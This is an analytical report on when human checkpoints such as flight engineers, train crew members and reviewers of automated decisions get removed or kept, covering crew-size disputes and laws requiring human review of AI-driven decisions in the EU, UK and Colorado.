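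The number of telephone operators was still growing in 1970, eight years before AT&T closed its last manual exchange. The census count includes operators at private switchboards in offices and hotels, and many others still handled calls that machines couldn't. Elevator operators had far less other work to move into. Quartz reported that, of 270 occupations in the 1950 census, the economist James Bessen found only elevator operator had since been eliminated by automation. A few elevator operators did last much longer. Goodwin's *The Closing of the Last Human Operated Elevators in Chicago* describes the city's last operators, who ran manual cars, probably dating from 1898, in the Fine Arts Building, where a theatre director valued the human contact.

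### A checker may be easier to remove

Telephone and elevator operators mainly did the work themselves, whereas the person at a human checkpoint mainly oversees a machine. Nobody could have made a call if AT&T had removed its operators before it installed automatic switches, but an insurer can stop having a clerk check claims and still send out payments, with more payment errors as the only immediate effect.

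The insurer might not even have to rebuild its ledger. A programmer could enter the same manager's staff number as the approver of every claim, and the ledger would accept it, though an auditor might object. Interdependence therefore probably protects checkers less than it protected operators, and AT&T's decades of delay are a poor guide to how long a checkpoint will last.

Telephone and elevator operators both did some checking, which designers reassigned to other people. AT&T assigned other workers to monitor calls. Otis's 1925 design without an operator kept a safety switch in the car, so passengers could now stop it themselves.

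### When AI can do the redesign

A switching cost protects a role only while redesign is expensive, and AI has made it much cheaper to rewrite software in another programming language. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in a language called Zig. He came to prefer Rust, which automatically prevents many of the memory errors that Bun had. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that choosing a language for such a project was "a one-way decision" until very recently.

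In May 2026, Sumner supervised Anthropic's AI, Claude, as it translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. Rather than do that, the team would have kept repairing the old version one bug at a time. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto's more general conclusion that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so".

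Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the story. But Willison found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's coding tool. Even Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator and a severe critic, accepts that the translation worked.

The project depended on an unusually good set of tests. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the team could run the same million or more checks on both the old and new code. Two more copies of Claude also looked for mistakes in each piece of code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be enough for a million lines that no person had reviewed. The doubt is reasonable, since the team later had to fix at least 19 new faults that the tests had missed. Still, the tests mainly had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, and 19 known faults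 are few for a change of this size.

If AI cut the cost of the insurer's redesign from $400,000 to $100,000, the insurer would recover the money in one year instead of four, and smaller insurers could also afford to remove their clerks.

AI would have helped AT&T less because, although it might have sped up the design of switches and billing systems, workers would still have had to rewire the exchanges, customers would have had to learn to dial, and regulators would have had to approve new prices. An insurer's software also rarely comes with a million tests covering everything people use it for. An AI could replace every connection it found in the ledger's code and pass every test, but if the fraud team relied on phoning the clerk, the insurer wouldn't find out until the team had nobody to call.

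## How did cockpits and trains keep or lose crew members?

Airlines and railways have often had to keep crew members they wanted to remove because a regulation or a union contract required it, whereas no law made AT&T employ telephone operators. New airliners have no flight engineer and American freight trains have no fireman, but airliners still have a second pilot and most American freight trains still have a second crew member. Nobody has had good figures for how many accidents any of these crew members prevented, so the outcome has depended heavily on which side had to prove its case.

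### What flight engineers did

A flight engineer looked after the machinery of a large aircraft so the pilots could concentrate on flying it. The historian Nick Komons traces the job in FAA's *World* (1981), the staff magazine of the US Federal Aviation Administration. In 1933, Pan American began carrying mechanics on flights to parts of Latin America where few airfields could repair an aircraft. By 1940, flight engineers on TWA's Boeing 307 were mainly taking over manual tasks from the pilots. Larger aircraft had many more items that needed the pilots' attention, with 188 on the two-engine DC-3 and 445 on the four-engine DC-6. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but Lockheed gave the flight engineer a separate panel and responsibility for 395 of them, leaving the pilots with 234.

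In 1948, after a series of fatal crashes the year before, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. But none of the crashes had happened because the plane lacked a flight engineer, and the weight limit left out the 73,000-pound DC-4, which had been in most of them. American Airlines protested that a flight engineer would have nothing to do on its DC-6s, because the only spare seat was out of reach of the controls. The Board replied that the engineer would still be an extra pair of eyes. But it had said the rule was meant to relieve pilots of mechanical work, which nobody could do from the spare seat.

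The Board also left airlines to decide whether the flight engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot, and two unions fought over the job. *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958) examined the dispute at Eastern Air Lines, which employed about 600 flight engineers. The Flight Engineers' International Association wanted qualifications that only a highly skilled mechanic could meet, while the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a trained pilot. Each warned that its members would not fly the new jets unless it got its way.

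The pilots also had jobs to protect. According to the FAA, one of the first big jets could do the work of five DC-6s with no more pilots than one DC-6 needed. American Airlines and some other carriers settled with both unions by adding a fourth person to the cockpit, who drew full pay but had no meaningful duties. Colleagues called this person the "featherbird", after "featherbedding", the practice of paying for unneeded work. Airlines needed nearly six years and a presidential commission to remove the fourth seat. By then, ALPA's members held the third seat on all but four U.S. airlines.

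### Three seats or two?

In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test. A manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew could fly the aircraft safely, given each member's workload and how easily they could reach the controls. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Union contracts could still require a third cockpit crew member. When United introduced the 737, its pilots wanted three people in a cockpit that Boeing had designed for two. Federal arbitrators found that two should eventually be enough but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 an arbitration panel required three for the length of the next contract. United flew the 737 with three people for about thirteen years, until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

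The dispute peaked in August 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, for two pilots. ALPA objected strongly. The FAA had no head at the time, so in March 1981 President Reagan asked three outsiders to review the decision and advise on the coming Boeing 757 and 767. John McLucas, a former FAA head, led the group, which also included a NASA pilot and an Air Force general.

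*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives a fair account of both sides' arguments. Most supporters of a third crew member argued that this person provided an extra margin of safety when several things went wrong at once, without claiming that two-person crews were unsafe. The third person could look for other aircraft, deal with calls from the cabin, notice the pilots' mistakes, and help if a pilot collapsed. Supporters also expected the new automatic systems to fail more often than the manufacturers claimed.

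Airlines and manufacturers replied that automation had removed most of the third crew member's work. They argued that someone with little to do gets bored and starts conversations, which distracts the pilots. A collapsed flight engineer could also be harder to deal with than a collapsed pilot, because a pilot would have to leave the controls to reach the engineer's panel. They also said the airline could stop calls from the cabin if those were a problem.

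Airlines and pilots both had money at stake, but McLucas and colleagues declined to explain either side's position by its financial interest. Airlines lose passengers and aircraft in crashes, and pilots lose their jobs when an airline goes bankrupt.

### What the 1981 Task Force found

The Task Force had 120 days. It held ten days of public hearings, and its members watched crews at work on dozens of flights. Experts, mostly from NASA and the Air Force, reviewed earlier studies and built a new set of accident data. The Task Force had plenty of experience to draw on, because two-person crews had been flying jets in the United States since the mid-1960s. In 1980, jets with two-person crews accounted for about 24% of the scheduled airline fleet and 42% of scheduled passenger departures.

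The new data covered 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
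| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews but more per hour flown, because their flights were shorter. The figures imply an average flight of about 55 minutes for two-person crews and an hour and 50 minutes for three-person crews. The Task Force considered departures the better measure because most accidents happen near airports. The only statistically significant difference was in the rate of all accidents per departure, crew-related or not. Most of that difference came from the Boeing 747, where the typical accident was an injury in turbulence.

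Other evidence was just as mixed. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often, but the reports were voluntary and often didn't give the crew's size. Three-person crews reported more near-collisions per flight. When a three-person crew spotted another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases. That is about the share expected if all three looked out equally well, and it doesn't show how often a pilot would have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway.

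The Task Force concluded that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety", either on the DC-9-80 or on the new Boeing and Airbus designs. Its evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that nobody had shown a benefit. The published rates imply that two-person crews had about 23 crew-related accidents in the decade, and chance alone could easily move such a count up or down by five. If a third crew member would have prevented one in ten of those accidents, the total would have fallen by only two or three, too few for the study to detect.

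A benefit of that size might still not have been worth its cost. Suppose a third crew member cost $100 a flight and prevented one crew-related accident in ten. At the two-person crews' accident rate, airlines would have spent nearly $700 million for each accident they avoided, and many of those accidents killed nobody. The third seat was therefore probably a legacy checkpoint on an aircraft designed for two, but not on a Constellation, where somebody had to run the engineer's panel.

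Pilots' opinions didn't settle the matter. The Task Force noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those who flew in pairs tended to think they were. Some of this difference may have reflected sound judgement about different aircraft. But if people mostly trust the arrangement they know, experienced staff who are surveyed about a checkpoint will tend to favour it while it exists and to approve of its absence a few years after someone removes it.

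### Why the third seat went when it did

Boeing was designing the 757 and 767 with identical cockpits so that a pilot could fly both, but Eastern, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third seat. The first 767s, due for FAA approval in July 1982, were also going to have three-person cockpits, and a two-person version was to follow in February 1983. After ALPA accepted the Task Force's verdict in July 1981, Boeing converted about thirty 767s already under construction to two-person cockpits. Only the Australian airline Ansett, whose unions insisted on a flight engineer, took the 767 with three seats.

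Boeing's conversion shows that the switching cost was bearable, at least while the aircraft were still in the factory. Once cockpits without an engineer's panel were in service, an airline that wanted the flight engineer back would have had to redesign the cockpit or pay someone to sit in a spare seat.

Airlines were already removing the third cockpit seat before Congress deregulated the American industry in October 1978, so competition from deregulation doesn't explain its removal very well. Jets with two-person crews were flying by the mid-1960s. Frontier's pilots gave up the third seat on the 737 in 1976, and Wien's pilots went on strike over its removal in 1977. By 1979, United and Western were the only American airlines still flying the 737 with three-person crews.

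Deregulation may have made it harder for those two to hold out. When the government controlled fares and routes, an airline could more easily recover a third salary from its passengers. After deregulation, it had to compete with airlines that paid only two. McLucas and colleagues urged the FAA to maintain safety standards as new competition pushed airlines to cut costs. But manufacturers had started on two-person cockpits long before deregulation, and those cockpits would probably have eliminated the third job eventually even without it.

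### One pilot in cruise

Manufacturers now want one of the two remaining pilots to fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, an arrangement called "extended minimum-crew operations". Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting, and the arrangement would reduce the number needed. European rules require two pilots on passenger jets, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether the new arrangement could be as safe.

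Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined interviews, a large survey and reviews of earlier research with two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to study how a lone pilot coped with normal flight and failures. In the concept they tested, one pilot was away for 150 minutes and, after waking, had to wait 15 minutes before taking any action or joining a decision.

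Crews in the A320 simulator handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest short. This result is only weakly reassuring, because few pilots took part and the pilot who had been resting was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

In the A350 simulator, most pilots had trouble keeping to the 15-minute wait. Several called it unrealistic, especially if the person waking up was the captain. The wait may also have been too short, since earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. One pilot, working alone during a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots caught the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This is only one case, but it is a rare direct observation of a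 second person helping to catch an error that the aircraft's systems had missed.

A second pilot also notices when the first falls ill. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulator study in which the other pilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart monitors can't yet match this, particularly when a pilot is confused rather than unconscious. Even healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, and a pilot flying alone for two and a half hours can't leave the seat.

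The study concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", not that the arrangement is dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. The arrangement is also closer to current practice than it sounds, because airlines already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during cruise, leaving the other in sole charge.

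The researchers also expected little financial benefit. They assumed that regulators would not relax the limits on pilots' working hours and that airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. Two sets of rules therefore protect the second pilot's role. Even if EASA allowed one pilot to fly alone in cruise, the limits on working hours could remove much of the reason to do so.

EASA has not set a date for considering smaller crews. Manufacturers are first to develop better cockpit technology, and airlines are to use it with two pilots. EASA will consider a smaller crew only if data from those flights show a safety benefit. In *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, Gilbert calls this a pause and notes that EASA had signalled in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first.

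### Railway firemen

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and kept enough water in the boiler to stop it from exploding. The fireman also watched the track on the side that the driver, whom American railways call the engineer, couldn't see well. A diesel locomotive has no fire, so most of this work disappeared. But in 1937, when diesels were still rare, the main American railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on any diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels. Like the 80,000-pound rule for aircraft, the agreement used weight as a stand-in for workload.

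Some states also had "full-crew" laws, which set a minimum crew size for trains. Arkansas passed one in 1907 that required six people, including a fireman, on many freight trains. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1911. The railways challenged the Arkansas laws again in the 1960s, long after diesels had replaced steam. In 1968 the Court ruled that the evidence on safety was mixed and that the legislature should weigh it.

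The unions said that the diesel fireman was needed for safety. They argued that a second person might see a road crossing or signal first, and that someone had to stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The fireman could also deal with engine faults while the train was moving, and learned the engineer's job by watching it. The railways considered the job featherbedding. They said most freight trains already had a brakeman riding in the cab who could keep lookout just as well.

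Both descriptions could be true, but of different trains. On a freight train with a brakeman in the cab, the fireman was a third lookout and probably added little. If the engineer had no other help in the cab, the fireman may have been an effective check on the engineer.

A presidential commission sided largely with the railways in 1962, and the unions rejected its advice. With a national strike looming, Congress forced the two sides into arbitration in August 1963. That November the arbitrators allowed railways to cut up to 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. The unions could choose which jobs to keep, so firemen could stay where they mattered most.

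The arbitrators also decided how the jobs would end. Railways could dismiss the newest firemen with severance pay. Those with two to ten years' service kept their rights unless the railway offered them a comparable job, and those with more than ten years could stay until they retired or left. Payrolls therefore shrank much more slowly than the need for firemen. The award lasted only two years, and the dispute continued until a 1972 agreement to eliminate the remaining posts as their holders left. Removal took even longer in states that still had full-crew laws, because the Supreme Court held in 1966 that the arbitration did not override those laws.

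The railways' best argument for removing the fireman was that a brakeman could keep watch. In the 1980s and 1990s they negotiated away most of the brakemen too. Each removal may have been reasonable at the time, but the case for removing the fireman had relied on a backup that later disappeared. A firm that removes checkpoints one at a time can make the same mistake without noticing, because it can justify each removal by pointing to the checks that remain.

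### The second person on a train

Most American freight trains now have two people, an engineer who drives and a conductor who is responsible for the train and its cargo. Railways have argued that the conductor no longer needs to ride in the cab. An automatic system called positive train control can stop a train that is going too fast or heading for certain kinds of collision. A conductor in a road vehicle could serve several trains, and railways in other countries run many trains with only a driver.

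The unions reply that the automatic system doesn't detect a car stuck on a crossing or repair a broken coupling far from the nearest road. Both sides also cite the July 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An engineer working alone parked an oil train without setting enough handbrakes, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A second crew member might have noticed that the brakes were too weak, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that having one would have prevented the accident.

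The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, has changed its mind about this evidence. When it proposed a two-person rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no reliable statistics to show whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal, saying the evidence didn't justify a rule. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and in April 2024 the FRA issued a rule requiring two people on most trains. The agency relied on studies of what conductors do, and on accidents such as one at Casselton, North Dakota, in 2013, where crew members moved undamaged oil cars away from a fire.

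This evidence shows that a second person is sometimes useful, but not how often, or whether a conductor in a road vehicle would do nearly as well. Few American railways have run one-person freight trains, so the country has no record of them comparable to the 14 years of two-person flying that the 1981 Task Force could examine.

The rail industry challenged the rule in court. Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule* reports that a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in August 2026. The majority held that the FRA had reasonably justified its safety rationale, and rejected the industry's claim of government overreach. That standard is much easier to meet than proving that two people are safer than one. It also leaves room for a later administration to try to withdraw the rule with a better explanation than the one that failed in 2021.

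### Who has to prove what?

The table compares the four roles on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| | Flight engineer | Second pilot | Railway fireman | Second train crew member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Gone from new airliners | Still required | Gone from freight trains | Still required on most trains |
| Who approves the crew | The FAA, for each aircraft design | Regulators, through a general minimum of two | Unions and railways by contract, and some states by law | The FRA, through a general minimum of two |
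| Who has to prove their case | In practice, those who wanted three | Those who want one | Neither side clearly, until Congress imposed arbitration | Railways that want one |
| Unions | Powerful but divided, and the pilots accepted the 1981 verdict | Powerful | Powerful, until Congress blocked a strike | Powerful |
| Equipment | New cockpits had no engineer's panel | No system yet replaces the second pilot's checks | Diesels had no fire | Automatic braking covers some dangers |
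| Help for those who lost their jobs | Older jets kept the job for decades, and pilots could move to other seats | None needed so far | Severance, job offers or tenure, by length of service | None needed so far |

All four roles had powerful unions, so union power doesn't explain why some survived and others disappeared. Unions did delay removal, keeping a third person in United's 737s for about thirteen years and firemen on diesels for decades. To remove the firemen, the railways needed Congress to impose arbitration, and the award still protected those with the longest service.

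Airlines had less to compensate crews for. By 1981, pilots held most of the third seats and used them as a first step towards becoming captain. The Task Force's verdict also applied to new aircraft, so three-person jets such as the Boeing 727 kept flying, some into the 2000s. Pilots lost future jobs and may have been promoted more slowly, but few lost the only job they had trained for. This may help explain why ALPA accepted the verdict.

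Equipment matters more than union power, but neither decides the outcome alone. Removing the engineer's panel and the coal fire took away the main work of the flight engineer and the locomotive fireman, and people then defended both roles as lookouts. Once lookout duty is the main reason for a job, its value depends on rare events that are very hard to count, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

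The Task Force's figures illustrate how the decision can depend on what has to be proved. Two-person crews had 0.27 fewer crew-related accidents per million departures than three-person crews, but there were so few accidents that the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 fewer to 0.5 more. A regulator that allows the smaller crew unless someone shows that it is worse would let the third person be removed, because the range includes zero. If the regulator instead required evidence that the smaller crew adds no more than 0.2 accidents per million departures, the third person would stay, because an increase of up to 0.5 is still plausible.

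American aviation law worked much like the more permissive of these rules. The manufacturer had to show that two people could fly the aircraft safely, but not that two were as safe as three. The FAA held that it could only accept or reject the crew size a manufacturer proposed, and could not require the manufacturer to test another. ALPA disputed this reading and asked for simulator trials with both crew sizes. The Task Force rejected the idea because it thought no practical trial could isolate the effect of crew size. It was probably right, but the union still had to prove the benefit of a third crew member and had no way to measure it.

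European regulators apply the stricter rule to the second pilot. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) similarly requires a railway that wants to start running trains with one person to apply for approval and submit a risk assessment.

Requiring strict proof that a reduced crew is safe can prevent anyone from getting that proof, because the best evidence would come from years of using smaller crews. The FAA avoided this problem with two-person jets by approving them one design at a time, starting with a fairly small aircraft, which built up the record that the Task Force later relied on. EASA's plan to try new technology with both pilots present is a cautious way to gather evidence. Such trials can show how often a system detects a drowsy pilot or catches a wrong entry that the second pilot would also have caught, but they can't fully show how a pilot behaves when nobody else is awake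 in the cockpit.

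## Do laws that require a human keep one in place?

Crew-size rules are easy to enforce because anyone can count the people in a cockpit. Most newer laws on automated decisions don't specify a number of people. Depending on what the law requires, a firm's cheapest way to comply is sometimes to remove the human reviewer.

### Three kinds of rule

A presence rule requires a person to take part in a decision. A capability rule requires that person to be able to do something specific, such as overturn the machine's result. An accountability rule holds someone responsible for the result, whether a person or a machine decided.

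Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications, and its AI system scores them and proposes to reject 900. A recruiter paid $30 an hour reviews the proposed rejections. The review costs $45 if the recruiter glances at each application for six seconds, and $4,500 if the recruiter spends ten minutes reading each one.

Under a presence rule, the employer pays the $45. The recruiter takes part in every rejection but changes almost none of them, so the checkpoint is nominal from the start.

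A capability rule also requires the employer to train the recruiter and give them the authority to overrule the system. That costs little per application, but the recruiter can still spend only six seconds on each one. If the rule also requires a proper review, the employer saves $4,455 by faking it. If the regulator catches one in 100 employers who do this, the penalty must exceed $445,500 to make faking unprofitable.

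An accountability rule makes the employer weigh the cost of the review against the harm it prevents. Suppose 18 of the 900 rejections are wrong, a careful recruiter would catch 12 of them, and the employer must pay $1,000 for each mistake that remains. The review saves $12,000, so the employer keeps it. If a better system makes only three mistakes and the recruiter would catch two, the review saves $2,000 and the employer drops it. This is a good outcome because the rule preserves a working checkpoint but allows the employer to remove a legacy one. But it depends on applicants finding out that they were wrongly rejected. If only one in ten does, the review saves $1,200 even when the system makes 18 mistakes, and the employer drops a check worth keeping.

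### Article 22 and the Uber cases

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) resembles a presence rule. It bars decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

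If "solely" in Article 22 were read literally, an employer could avoid the rule by having someone click "reject". In 2018, European data protection authorities issued guidance that a token gesture doesn't count, so having a person present isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Drivers tested this reading against Uber in the Dutch courts. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud, and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. As with crew sizes, the result depended on which side had the burden of proof.

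A later case was simpler because Uber had no human reviewers. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts when its software suspected fraud or found low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated in the case.

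Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that the authority also faulted Uber for not telling drivers that software was making these decisions. The authority believes the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in the decisions. If so, the mandate has helped to put people into a process that ran without them, although Uber's statement doesn't show how often they lift a block. The fine came six years after the drivers complained in 2020, and a violation would have been harder to detect at a company whose employees approved every decision without reviewing it.

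The EU's Court of Justice addressed another way around Article 22 in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision if it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". By the same reasoning, a company that sells applicant scores could come under Article 22 even if an employer's recruiter formally makes the hiring decision.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight mainly concern what the overseer must be able to do. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software that filters or evaluates job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice and miss what it fails to flag), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the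 organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, so a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, can be enough. Both also concern what the overseer is able to do, and a recruiter who can reverse any rejection may never do so. An employer that allowed only six seconds per application would be in a weaker position, because it would find it hard to argue that it had supported the recruiter properly.

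Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if applying it would be disproportionate.

The EU has postponed the duties for hiring software, which were due to apply from August 2026. Most global companies now have until December 2027, according to McClune (2026) in *AI's human in the loop means you*. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the delay suggested August 2028 as the latest date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. McClune also complains that nobody has explained exactly how to comply or who the human should be.

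### Review after the decision

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU but has since reversed its default rule. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation may generally make significant decisions without a human if it provides the safeguards in the new Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

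British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament has written into law a test that European authorities had to read into the word "solely", but it has also made the consequences of failing that test much less serious. Ministers can also decide by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

Colorado's new law also puts the human review after the decision. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, loans and several other matters. It covers a tool that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If the decision goes against someone, they can ask for a "meaningful human review", which the organisation must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

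The Colorado Act defines that review strictly. The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand what the tool's output was based on. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". This last condition concerns what the reviewer does, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what an overseer is able to do.

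In November 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules for applying the Act, although they were not yet final in early December. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that an employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" the reviewer.

The rules also presume that a score or ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who picks the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no evidence to rebut it.

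### One rejected applicant

Suppose the employer's system scores an applicant 41 out of 100, below its cut-off of 60, and recommends rejection. The table shows how each law would apply to three ways of handling that recommendation.

| | EU, GDPR | EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | UK | Colorado (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful if a capable person oversees the system | Lawful with the Article 22C safeguards | Lawful with notice, an explanation and review on request |
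| A recruiter clicks "reject" without reading | Same as if nobody looked | Possibly lawful if the recruiter has the training, authority and support to overrule the system | Same as if nobody looked | Same as if nobody looked |
| A recruiter reads the application and sees the score | Outside Article 22 | Lawful | Outside Article 22C | Same duties, unless the employer proves an independent review |

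A token reviewer comes closest to satisfying the AI Act, because a trained recruiter with the power to overrule the system may meet its requirements on paper. Token review doesn't satisfy the GDPR, but the violation can go undetected because the applicant sees the same rejection letter whether the recruiter spent six seconds or ten minutes on the application. An employer in the EU therefore has a reason to spend $45 on token review to appear compliant.

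In the UK, an employer can avoid the Article 22C safeguards by using a token reviewer, as long as no one detects it. But an honest employer can automate the rejections and offer human intervention afterwards. That intervention could also be token, since Article 22C doesn't itself define how thorough it must be.

In Colorado, an employer gains nothing from a token reviewer at the screening stage, because the presumption applies anyway. The cheapest lawful option is to remove the recruiter from screening and review applications only when rejected applicants ask. If 5% of the 900 rejected applicants ask, the employer pays $225 for 45 reviews instead of $4,500 for all 900. But if the 18 people the system wrongly rejected are no more likely to ask than anyone else, only about one of them gets a review, whereas a recruiter who read every application would have caught 12 mistakes. Applicants who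 know they were well qualified may be more likely to ask, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

Applicants also need enough information to decide whether to ask for a review. Under the Act, the employer must explain within 30 days what part the tool played in the rejection. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of telling a candidate that an automated score had counted equally with the interviewers' scores, which is much more useful for that decision than a bare rejection.

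To avoid these duties, an employer has to show that its managers decided independently. The evidence can include their expertise, their authority, the time they had, what else they examined, and decisions in which they disagreed with the tool. Disagreement is weak evidence, though, because a careless manager could reverse a few rejections at random to create a record of disagreement. The time a manager spent and the notes they made before seeing the score would be better evidence.

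The employer could also ask its vendor to replace the score with a written summary. Senate Bill 26-189 exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But a summary that opens by noting an unexplained gap in someone's career could influence a recruiter as much as a score of 41. The exemption should not cover summaries that amount to recommendations, but a regulator would have to read them to tell whether they do.

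### Can a mandate legitimise a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green found that all three approaches relied on people being able to oversee algorithms well, and that the available evidence suggested they could not.

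Green argued that these policies can therefore do harm. An agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, while the agency and the vendor can blame the official for mistakes. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead.

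The review shows what lawmakers assumed, but it is weaker evidence that mandates lead agencies to adopt bad systems. To show that, a researcher would need cases where an agency would have rejected an algorithm if no official could review its decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency adopted MIDAS and for a time ran it with no human involvement, so agencies don't always need a human reviewer to justify adopting a system.

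MIDAS also illustrates the case for mandates. Its fraud findings were wrong less often when a reviewer took part, but the agency had little reason of its own to pay for review. A mandate can make an organisation pay for a check that protects others, and can give people a reviewer who will hear their side.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights supports human review, but its September 2026 report found that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs the time and practical power to act on that view.

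The committee also recommended an independent oversight body and a law requiring prior approval for high-risk systems. The government has not enacted these recommendations. Prior approval would move Britain some way towards Green's proposal, since someone would examine a system before it started making decisions.

Green and the committee agree that a token reviewer is useless. They differ mainly over how much an informed and independent reviewer can achieve. A stricter mandate is the right response if better working conditions make reviewers effective, but if even well-supported reviewers miss most errors, it mainly provides reassurance at greater expense. Green's proposal has the advantage of requiring agencies to find out which is true of their own system before they use it.

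### Making someone answer for the result

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had questioned human review as a safeguard. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

British banks already work under such a rule. Each bank must make named senior managers responsible for the main parts of its business, and regulators can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A manager responsible for a million automated decisions can't review them all, but can limit what the system may do, order audits, and stop it if losses rise.

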